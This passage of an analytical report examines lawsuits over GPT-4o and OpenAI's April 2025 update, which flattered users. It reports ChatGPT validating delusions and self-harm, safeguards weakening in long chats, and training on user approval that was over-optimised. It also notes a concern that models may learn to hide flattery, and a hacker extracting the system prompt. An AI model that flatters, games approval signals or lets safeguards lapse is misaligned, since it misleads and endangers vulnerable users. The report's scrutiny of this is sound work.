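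On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards are less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first, it said, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The Raines' lawyers added this to the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* in October 2025. It is the most useful admission in any of the suits because it describes something very close to what the families say happened.

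Together these make a good argument that OpenAI used the wrong tests, but a much weaker one that it ran out of time. A week was long enough to run a fair number of long conversations, and without them OpenAI would probably have missed the problem even with six more months. It also had more than a year after the launch with nobody rushing it to finish the safety review, yet GPT-4o was still weak in long conversations when the company published the GPT-5 scores. The lawyers allege that OpenAI learned of the weakness either during the shortened tests or in the months afterwards, and the company's phrase "we have learned over time" fits the second better. If OpenAI learned of it later, it is open to the different but still serious charge that it kept selling the model without a warning.

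The scores also have smaller problems. The lawyers do not identify which of GPT-4o's many versions OpenAI tested in 2025, and the newer test may have been harder for reasons other than conversation length. The lawyers also overstate the case against the original testing, since outside red teamers had held longer conversations with the model before the launch.

More time might have let OpenAI follow up on the attachment that some red teamers had shown to the voice mode. This may be a better argument for delay than those the Raines' lawyers made in their section on the launch. But a few weeks would not have been enough, since the company's first study of such effects came only that autumn.

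### The rushed rulebook

The Raines' lawyers also allege that the rush to launch GPT-4o forced OpenAI to cut short its work on the Model Spec, and that the resulting document contradicted itself. It told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm and provide crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. A model following these instructions could hardly tell a curious question from a suicidal one. The lawyers say OpenAI told the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material but only to "take extra care" with those about suicide.

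This would connect the launch date to the harm more directly than the catastrophic-risk tests do. But the lawyers cite nothing to show that the Model Spec was rushed, and in their amended complaint they argue that OpenAI deliberately removed an older rule, in force from July 2022 to May 2024, that required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. If OpenAI removed the rule to keep people talking, a later launch date would not have kept it in place. The new theory makes OpenAI look worse, but it also makes the week of testing less important.

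Other plaintiffs' evidence about that change is mixed. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* describes a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, whose lawyers include a screenshot from 9 April 2024 in which ChatGPT refuses to answer questions about recreational drugs. The parents allege that GPT-4o arrived a month later with substantially different instructions. According to the Carrier complaint, however, Alice asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts in March 2024, when the older rule was supposedly in force. Instead of refusing to discuss the subject, ChatGPT encouraged her to talk to someone she trusted, call a helpline and consider therapy. The old rule may have been less absolute in practice than the Raines' lawyers suggest, or it may have covered requests for harmful material but allowed supportive advice.

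### Which version did the harm?

OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly after its May 2024 launch, but many of the complaints treat it as one product that was defective from the first day. The dates make it harder to blame the launch.

Carrier's lawyers come close to saying that the harm came from the 2025 updates. GPT-4o became Alice's default model in May 2024, and they write that ChatGPT kept replying to her appropriately throughout that year, "until updates to the product's design" changed its behaviour. Even in January 2025, when she told it that she wanted to hurt herself, they describe its reply as fairly neutral and say that it appropriately encouraged her to seek human connection. If they are right, a longer review in May 2024 could not have tested the versions that did the harm, because they did not exist yet. Florida's lawyers face the same problem because they describe sycophancy as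 a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025.

The Raines' lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence about the model that Adam used. But OpenAI was explaining what had gone wrong with HH, the April 2025 update, which it finished releasing two weeks after Adam died. The quotation doesn't show that earlier versions flattered people too, though the lawyers can argue that they did, and Adam's conversations may well prove it.

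Alice Carrier used ChatGPT during the days when HH was live. But one of the sycophantic replies her lawyers quote from that month dates from 21 April, when she was probably still talking to GG, and she died about two months after OpenAI withdrew HH. If her lawyers are right about how ChatGPT behaved in May and June, the rollback did not remove the problem, and the version OpenAI restored was also dangerous. That may be the suit's most important claim for judging the April decision.

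### What the plaintiffs do not need to prove

The lawsuits could continue even if the families fail to prove that OpenAI rushed its safety reviews before the launch. According to the Raines' lawyers, California law treats a product's design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Neither test depends on how long the manufacturer spent on safety reviews. The families must also show that the defect was a substantial factor in the death.

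The Raines' lawsuit cites Adam's conversations with ChatGPT as evidence. Their lawyers report that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Nobody at OpenAI intervened, and the software never ended a conversation. The lawyers say OpenAI's systems recorded these scores at the time, but they do not explain how they obtained them. It would matter in court whether the scores came from OpenAI's logs or from running the messages through its software afterwards.

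For the delusion cases, Florida's lawyers cite an outside analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, of Allan Brooks's chat logs. Brooks, one of the November plaintiffs, came to believe over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery, because ChatGPT kept telling him so. Adler found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. This is better evidence of sycophancy than anything the complaints contain about the launch, because Adler is a named expert and anyone with the logs can check his work.

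The week of testing would still help the plaintiffs on claims that depend on OpenAI's conduct. They also allege negligence, and the Raines seek punitive damages, so a jury might award much more if it believed OpenAI had knowingly rushed a risky product.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI has said little about the launch in its public responses to these suits. It sent the Raines its sympathies and said it was reviewing their filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. It gave Carrier a similar reply. Its fullest public defence of the testing is still the one it gave the Post and Fortune in 2024.

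OpenAI said in June 2026 that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). The Raines' lawyers acknowledge in their complaint that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam crisis resources and suggested that he reach out for help, but they call the resources perfunctory and say that it always continued the conversation. The two sides may largely agree on what ChatGPT said, but they disagree about whether mentioning a hotline and then continuing the conversation is enough.

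OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that the company has since added protections for minors and people in distress. Those protections do little to defend the product as it was in 2024 and early 2025, and the plaintiffs will probably cite them as evidence that a safer design was possible.

### The cases so far

The first important ruling was procedural. After a hearing on 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve cases, including the Raines' and the seven from November, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. The combined proceeding is called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). One judge in San Francisco would manage the shared questions, so the parties would not have to gather the same evidence twelve times.

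OpenAI supported the plan. The Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Murphy did not record their reasons, but the Raines had the oldest case and perhaps the most to lose from a delay. He paused all twelve cases until the courts assigned a judge to run the proceeding. During the pause, nobody could file motions over discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial) or further challenges to the complaints, but the parties still had to discuss discovery disputes that were already open. Murphy did not set a trial date or consider whether the allegations were true.

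Discovery may be the stage of the lawsuits that reveals the most about the launch. The lawyers who asked to coordinate the cases expected to collect terabytes of electronic data and to question OpenAI's employees under oath. Messages from April and May 2024 could show who asked for more time before the launch and who refused.

The proceeding has since grown, and by June 2026 Carrier's lawyers counted at least 18 related cases. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more on the day the eight states sued, and they expect those cases to join JCCP 5431. Florida and the eight other states are suing in their own courts, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel, as Bernard and Hendrix point out. Those courts could reach different answers.

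States can also get documents without waiting for a trial. In June 2026, a group of 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI, and New York's served a subpoena, a legal demand for records. The subpoena covered advertising, user engagement and retention, health and consumer data, the treatment of minors and older people, deep-learning models, and internal company policies, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Records on engagement and internal policies could include the user data and release rules behind the April 2025 update. OpenAI said it would cooperate. A dozen of the attorneys general did not answer the Associated Press when it asked for details.

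## Why did OpenAI ship the April 2025 update after its testers objected?

OpenAI released HH, the April 2025 update, because users in the A/B test liked it, and the company gave that result more weight than its own testers' doubts. OpenAI has admitted this, which makes the decision easier to study than the 2024 launch. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said some experts had a vague sense that the model was off, while employees told The New York Times that a team had noticed the same fault users complained about days later.

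### How HH became the favourite

OpenAI made many candidates for the April 2025 update, each in a slightly different way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its engineers wanted a model that was better at science, coding and vaguer things such as intuition, and were also improving ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI adds that the update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback and add fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

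HH stood out among the handful of versions that reached the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day, employees told the reporters. OpenAI claimed less in its own post, writing that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company didn't say how many people took part, how long the test ran or how far ahead HH was.

The Model Behavior team then did its vibe check and thought HH felt off. Over the years this team had helped turn ChatGPT from what the reporters call a prudent robot into a warm, empathetic friend, so its members were unlikely to dislike a model merely for being friendly.

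### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI published its account a week after the release. The Times published its own seven months later.

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Some expert testers | The Model Behavior team |
| What bothered them | The model felt "slightly off", and some testers were concerned about its tone and style | HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language |
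| Did they name sycophancy? | Not explicitly, in the hands-on testing | The team opened a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss it |
| Who says so | The company | One team member for the objection, three employees for the channel |

In both accounts, testers told OpenAI before the release that something was wrong with the model's manner, but the accounts conflict on whether anyone called the problem sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". If the team had already opened a channel about sycophancy in HH, OpenAI's statement leaves out the most important part of the warning.

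Both accounts could still be accurate. OpenAI's statement covered only the hands-on testing, so the testers may have called HH "slightly off" in their formal feedback and used the word sycophancy only on Slack. OpenAI also wrote that *some* testers were more concerned about tone, so others may have worried about flattery. The two concerns may even have been the same complaint, because a model that starts praising people extravagantly has changed its tone. Colleagues could have disagreed about whether such a complaint was a comment on style or a warning.

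The date of the channel matters a lot, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say when it opened or who read it. They mention it between the vibe check and the release. OpenAI admits that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the channel may have continued an earlier discussion. The reporters also don't attribute their description of HH as over-eager and over-validating to anyone. It is presumably the team's view, but it could include what people worked out afterwards.

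Both sides have an interest in how the story is told. OpenAI wrote its post after a week of ridicule, and ignoring a vague warning is less embarrassing than ignoring a precise one. The employees spoke after families had sued and HH's faults were well known, and people in that position tend to remember their doubts as sharper than they were. The evidence is good that testers objected to HH's manner and fairly good that the team discussed sycophancy on Slack. Nobody has shown that the people who approved HH had seen the word "sycophancy" before they approved it.

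Internal records may settle why OpenAI shipped the update. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena New York's attorney general served in June 2026 also covers ChatGPT's sycophancy. Investigators would likely want the messages from the Slack channel.

The Times reporters wrote only that performance metrics "won out over vibes". They didn't identify who made the decision or claim that engagement counted for more than the other results. Some later retellings go further than this evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (February 2026), which summarised the Times report, says management overrode the team's concerns about sycophancy because engagement metrics took priority.

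### "The wrong call"

OpenAI said it released the update because of positive signals from users. The update had good evaluations and A/B results, and OpenAI described its choice as whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It called the release "the wrong call" and said the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important" that its other measurements had missed.

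OpenAI admits this plainly, but it describes the choice in a way that favours the people who made it. "Only" and "subjective" make the objection sound like a matter of taste, although the testers were experienced designers who knew the company's behaviour rules well. The A/B results were also subjective, since a thumbs-up records a user's feeling. The main difference is that OpenAI could count thousands of thumbs-ups.

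OpenAI could also have delayed HH for a few days to compare how HH and GG replied to a set of bad ideas, but it wrote as if it could only ship the update or withhold it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff were already working on tests for sycophancy and that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters mention a deadline like the one that limited testing in May 2024, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

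In July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed the question of who had authorised the release among the things the public did not know.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began sending HH to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Altman announced on X that the company had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality". His post doesn't show whether he knew that testers had questioned the new personality.

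The company did little else to publicise the update, and later explained that it had expected the change to be fairly subtle. That expectation may partly explain why the objection failed, since people who think an update is minor have less reason to worry when a colleague finds its manner slightly odd.

Over the weekend users posted many examples on social media. Georgetown Law collected several, including praise for a business that would sell literal "shit on a stick". When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT reportedly replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These are users' own reports, and people who look for absurd answers will find more of them than other users do.

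But the flattery also turned up in ordinary work. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) recalls that when she asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal". She says she enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt. According to Goldman, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing the old and new prompts. The old one supposedly told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

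Pliny's text is unofficial, but it is consistent with what Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote on X. Georgetown Law notes that he said the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". In its own account, OpenAI blamed the training and mentioned the system prompt only as a remedy. If McLaughlin was right, and if the testers saw HH with the same instructions, part of what bothered them may have come from a few lines of text that OpenAI could have rewritten quickly.

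On Monday 28 April the teams behind ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the company began a full return to GG. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Altman posted on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would "hopefully" follow later that day, Fortune reported.

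Everyone was on the older version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI published its first explanation that night. Some of the first people to receive HH may therefore have used it for about five days, though the new system prompt presumably restrained it for the last two.

OpenAI caught the problem quickly because HH's flattery was ridiculous enough to annoy many users. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It therefore had no good way to notice users who liked the flattery but were being harmed by it.

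### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". That version, GG, was probably more balanced than HH, since it had been the default for a month without a comparable outcry. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Engadget reported. HH was the latest update and GG was the one before it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries take him to have meant both.

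They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. So within a week OpenAI had twice accepted a flaw in the model's manner to keep a measurable improvement, the second time after its chief executive had publicly described the flaw.

The second decision is easier to defend than the first. OpenAI was dealing with an emergency, and it knew from a month's use that GG would at least not cause another uproar. It was also testing further fixes, and it may have kept the new instruction against flattery in GG's system prompt.

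The restored version was still the default for hundreds of millions of people a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT acted as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some of them through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters don't sort these cases by version, so the total doesn't show how much harm HH or GG did. It does suggest that withdrawing HH left much of the problem in place.

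Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Users could see what was wrong with HH and forced OpenAI to withdraw it. A model that flattered users more mildly could do more harm over time because few people would complain.

### Was it unreasonable to overrule the testers?

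Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks OpenAI made an understandable mistake. He estimates that the company had something like hundreds of signals about HH from its checks, and that they looked good apart from the testers' unease. AI researchers spend their careers improving scores, so they tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

Gut feelings about models are also hard to trust. Lambert writes that odd models are common, and that a tester can struggle to work out what is wrong or whether anything is. Many programmers still thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because it hallucinated and behaved strangely, but its faults were minor compared with HH's. Presumably some testers had felt uneasy about models like that too, and nothing terrible followed.

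One can defend OpenAI more strongly than Lambert does. Any change in personality may feel wrong to people who know the old one well, and a few designers in San Francisco are a poor sample of 500 million users. If vague unease were enough to stop a release, the testers' tastes would decide what everyone else could use. OpenAI could also undo an update within a day or so, which made a mistake look easy to fix, though a rollback doesn't help someone who has already stopped taking medication.

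The strength of this defence depends on how often testers had raised doubts about updates that then turned out fine, and OpenAI hasn't published that. If they found something slightly off in every version, the company could learn very little from their remark about HH, but if they seldom said it, OpenAI should have asked them a lot more questions.

The case against OpenAI starts from the purpose of the vibe check, which was to catch what the metrics missed. If a company releases a model whenever the metrics are good, the check has no effect on which models it releases. Simon Willison called OpenAI's decision to favor the metrics over the testers' objections the "biggest miss" of the episode. Lambert makes a similar point by citing Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is often measuring the wrong thing.

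OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so a model could flatter everyone and still score well. HH's good scores therefore didn't contradict the testers. Neither did the A/B results, since people often like flattery. OpenAI weighed hundreds of pieces of favorable evidence against one objection from the testers, but hardly any of that evidence was about what they had noticed.

The testers' objection called for a closer look, though this doesn't mean they should have had a veto. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reporters describe a closer look.

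A tester who reported that HH validated people too much was reporting a possible breach of OpenAI's published rules, which makes the objection harder to dismiss as taste. In its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models "don't be sycophantic", and Fortune quotes the company as writing that sycophancy "erodes trust". Under the Spec, a model asked for a critique should be a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". Adler told Goldman it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

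The critics have a weaker case under the Model Spec if the testers said only that HH felt off, because nobody would necessarily have connected that with the passage on sycophancy. But a natural next step would have been to ask the testers which part of the Model Spec HH seemed to break. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had nothing better to go on than their judgement.

OpenAI's leaders also had some reason to think that the way a model talks to people could matter a great deal. In March 2025 Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few deputies to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times reporters that the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar".

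The emails, sent weeks before anyone had to decide about HH, were a warning about people's reactions to ChatGPT, not about HH itself. Many of the writers seem to have been delighted. Nobody has reported whether the people who approved the update knew about the emails.

OpenAI's study with M.I.T. gave another reason for caution. It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and found that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use was the cause, because lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more. But it makes it less clear that HH's higher rate of daily return was good news. The Times reporters don't say whether the release team knew the results. OpenAI has since acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" at the time.

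Given what OpenAI knew on 24 April, it was reasonable to question whether the testers were right, but much less reasonable to release the update without finding out. A few days of pointed questions would probably have been enough. This is true even if OpenAI's account of the warning is accurate. If the employees' account is accurate, the company had received a specific complaint about something its own rules discouraged, and had no test results with which to answer it.

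Lambert writes that a surprising number of well-respected people he knew in AI thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only because of the reaction. He disagrees and blames an error in training and evaluation. He writes that people who train models' behaviour at the leading labs had told him their priorities, and that keeping users coming back "isn't remotely on their radar".

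That was in May 2025, before Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that return rates had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team and that HH had done well on them. Both accounts can be true, since the people who train a model and the people who choose which version to release may care about different things. The later reporting still makes the decision look less innocent than Lambert thought, because a version that kept people coming back had an advantage whether or not anyone wanted it to flatter them. But there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI set out to make a model that flattered users, and the company withdrew HH within days even though it had won the A/B test. By then, so many users were mocking HH that OpenAI had little choice.

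## Why did the update flatter users, and why did the user tests approve it?

HH probably did well in its A/B test because OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval and then judged it largely by users' approval. Flattery could raise the scores at both stages. OpenAI has explained the training only in outline, but reporters and outside researchers have filled in some of the details.

### The thumbs signal

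For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It later acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and said it believed the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

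OpenAI hasn't said what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal had. A made-up example shows how the balance could have tipped. Suppose that every answer gets two scores between 0 and 1 in training: P from the primary signal and U from user approval. If w is the share of the weight that goes to user approval, the total reward is:

(1 − w) · P + w · U

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business idea. An honest answer gets P = 0.8 because it is accurate, but only U = 0.5 because it is disappointing. A flattering answer gets P = 0.6 and U = 0.9.

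| Weight on user approval (w) | Total for the honest answer | Total for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two answers tie when w is one third. Training makes honest answers more common below that value and flattering answers more common above it. An engineer could therefore reverse the direction of the training by raising w from 0.3 to 0.4, which might seem like a small adjustment, without anyone wanting a flattering model.

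The tipping point depends on the gaps between the scores. The honest answer is 0.2 ahead on P and 0.4 behind on U, so the tipping point is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. If the primary signal gave the flattering answer only 0.4, the tipping point would rise to one half, and OpenAI could safely give users' ratings more weight.

The tipping point can also move during training. If the model learned a kind of flattery that users liked even more, so that U rose from 0.9 to 1, flattery would score higher at any weight above about 0.29. A weight of 0.3 that was safe at the start of training would then be unsafe by the end.

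Lambert suspects that something like this happened. He infers that OpenAI built a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that it "likely proved too easy to over-optimize against", meaning the chatbot found easy ways to get a high predicted rating without becoming more useful. He adds that training with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, since the weight given to each reward matters, but he is right that simplicity matters too. A model can compliment users on any subject, but it has to know some tax law to answer a tax question correctly.

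### Why users' ratings favour agreement

Companies have long trained chatbots on ratings from paid workers, who judge answers to other people's questions. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is usually judging an answer about their own idea, argument or marriage. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, especially if that person is the user.

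Users also choose when to rate. Lambert says he has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down out of frustration, which gives a company fairly clear information, but a thumbs-up may come mostly from people the chatbot has pleased for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

Paid workers can also favour answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Anthropic researchers analysed the data that companies use to teach models what people prefer, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would choose. They also found that several companies' AI assistants were sycophantic and would wrongly admit to mistakes when a user questioned them. A 2022 Anthropic study found that training on human feedback doesn't remove sycophancy and may encourage models to keep it, according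 to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

This research makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, since human approval was already known to pull models towards agreement. But if people's preferences also helped to shape the primary reward signal, it may have restrained sycophancy less well than OpenAI suggests. The company hasn't published enough about that signal for outsiders to tell.

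### Changes tested one at a time

OpenAI thinks the individually promising changes in the April update may each have "played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The same example shows how this can happen. If w starts at zero and each of three changes adds 0.12 to it, the honest answer still wins by 0.76 to 0.64 with any one change. With all three, w is 0.36 and the flattering answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69.

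The real changes were more varied than this. One involved memory, which lets ChatGPT use facts about the user and past conversations, so it may give the model more to agree with. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. The system message may also have contributed, judging by Aidan McLaughlin's remark about it. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the flattery each of these caused.

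Lambert notes that features like memory are extremely hard to test, because the company would have to invent test users with the histories and habits of real people. A model may do fine on prepared questions with no user history attached, yet behave differently with someone whose history it has stored.

OpenAI's mistake was that none of the tests it ran on the combined model measured flattery, not that it tested the changes separately. Ten changes can combine in more than a thousand ways, so no company could test every combination. Lambert attributes the failure to OpenAI making its training more complicated faster than it improved its tests.

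### LUPO and the staff warnings

OpenAI had already used user approval in GPT-4o's training before it added the thumbs signal. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, December 2025), OpenAI moved towards one-click feedback from users and away from professionals' evaluations, and this helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

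*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of the article on Jonathan Low's blog, reports that staff called the training method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two answers to the same question and asked which was better. OpenAI turned the choices into a signal for training GPT-4o. One person who worked on the model described this as training it "to copy the users" and their preferences in these comparisons, after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

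LUPO differs from the thumbs signal because users compare two answers instead of rating one. If the Journal's sources are right, user approval had been shaping GPT-4o since before its launch in May 2024, and OpenAI added the thumbs signal a year later. That would help explain why Altman thought the last couple of updates were sycophantic, and why the problem didn't disappear when OpenAI withdrew HH. OpenAI didn't mention LUPO in its May 2025 post. It didn't deny having used other kinds of user feedback, but a reader could easily conclude from the post that training on users' ratings had started with HH.

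Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, people who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal. Engineers kept using the signals for later updates because the model had been so successful with users. The employees who gave the warning had apparently identified a likely cause before the vibe checkers noticed a symptom in one version of the model.

The Journal's sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't say how many employees gave the warnings, when they gave them, who heard them or what they meant by "unsafe". They may have meant flattery, or they may have worried that users' preferences would weaken the model's refusals of dangerous requests. A warning about *overuse* is also easy to accept without changing anything, because everyone can agree that too much would be bad. In the example, such a warning amounts to saying that w is getting too high, and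 only a measurement of sycophancy could have shown whether it was.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company carefully balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable. She was describing OpenAI's practice in December 2025, when Altman was asking for better use of user signals. Her statement doesn't cover the earlier warnings.

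### Winning on LM Arena

LM Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which AI companies follow closely. Before the 2024 launch, OpenAI put an anonymous version of GPT-4o on the site, and it did far better than the company had expected. After the launch, GPT-4o topped the ranking with record scores.

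Prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals were more popular, but people who worked on the model told the Journal that these versions showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests in areas such as science and reasoning.

The gap between popularity and capability doesn't prove that GPT-4o was winning by flattery. Most people use ChatGPT for everyday jobs such as drafting an email, and a model can become better at those without solving more physics problems. A clearer layout or a quicker answer could win a lot of votes. Lambert allows that even HH may have been "a far better assistant" for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. Someone should still have asked what people liked so much, and none of the accounts describes anyone at OpenAI trying to find out.

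The LM Arena result also gave less independent support than it seemed to. OpenAI's training signal, its internal "win rate" and LM Arena's public ranking all relied on people choosing between two answers, so any quirk in people's preferences would affect all three. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, also argues that companies could exploit the site's lack of transparency to raise their scores. Lambert notes that LM Arena responded to the criticism.

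GPT-4o's popularity had direct commercial value. OpenAI tracked the model's effect on daily user numbers, displayed the figures on internal dashboards and praised them at staff meetings. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that training on user signals gave those figures "a 'wow' bump". An employee who wanted less of this training would have been arguing against a visible source of ChatGPT's growth.

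### What the A/B test could see

If OpenAI had run an A/B test on the honest and flattering answers in the example, the test would have recorded 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. It would have left out P, because users don't supply that score. An A/B test of approval works like a reward with w set to 1, so it would favour the flattering version even if OpenAI had given users' ratings very little weight in training. OpenAI later admitted that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show in enough detail how the model was performing on sycophancy.

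Return rates have a similar weakness, because someone who talks to ChatGPT every night for confirmation of their suspicions about their family also counts as a returning user. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about a user who posed as someone with an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, and got them. A person with the disorder might have given that answer a thumbs-up and come back for more, and the test would have recorded a success.

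Another weakness was that OpenAI "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time", as it said in its first explanation of the failure, quoted by Engadget. Users may enjoy compliments at first but find them irritating within days, and a delusion may take weeks to form.

Yet many users turned against HH within a weekend, so the harm to ChatGPT's reputation did not take weeks. There are at least two possible explanations for why the public mocked a model that users in the A/B test liked. The two groups may have mostly agreed, with the people posting screenshots being a vocal minority whom an average would hide. Or users in the test may each have seen the flattery alone and taken it at face value, while people on social media saw dozens of examples side by side and realised that ChatGPT was flattering everyone. OpenAI could probably tell which is closer to the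 truth from the ratings it collected while everyone was using HH, but it hasn't published them.

### Do people really prefer flattery?

The best evidence comes from two randomised experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one, 804 people read a story about a dispute and imagined being its narrator, whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Some then read an AI answer that took the narrator's side, and the others read an answer that agreed with the Reddit users.

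In the other experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat some people's behaviour as justified and other people's as unjustified. In both experiments, everyone then rated the model and their own conduct.

| Effect of a flattering answer compared with a critical one | Reading about a dispute | Discussing one's own conflict |
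|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% | −10% |

A company that ran this as an A/B test would normally see only the first two rows, and both would support releasing the flattering model. It would have no way of knowing that the same people had become surer of themselves and less willing to make peace.

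The participants couldn't have warned OpenAI either, because they described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The reading experiment also varied whether the answer sounded like a close friend or a machine, and this made no difference to how people judged the dispute. Some of OpenAI's testers were worried about HH's tone and style, but this result suggests that fixing the tone might leave the more harmful part of the behaviour untouched, since a model can also validate people in a flat, neutral voice.

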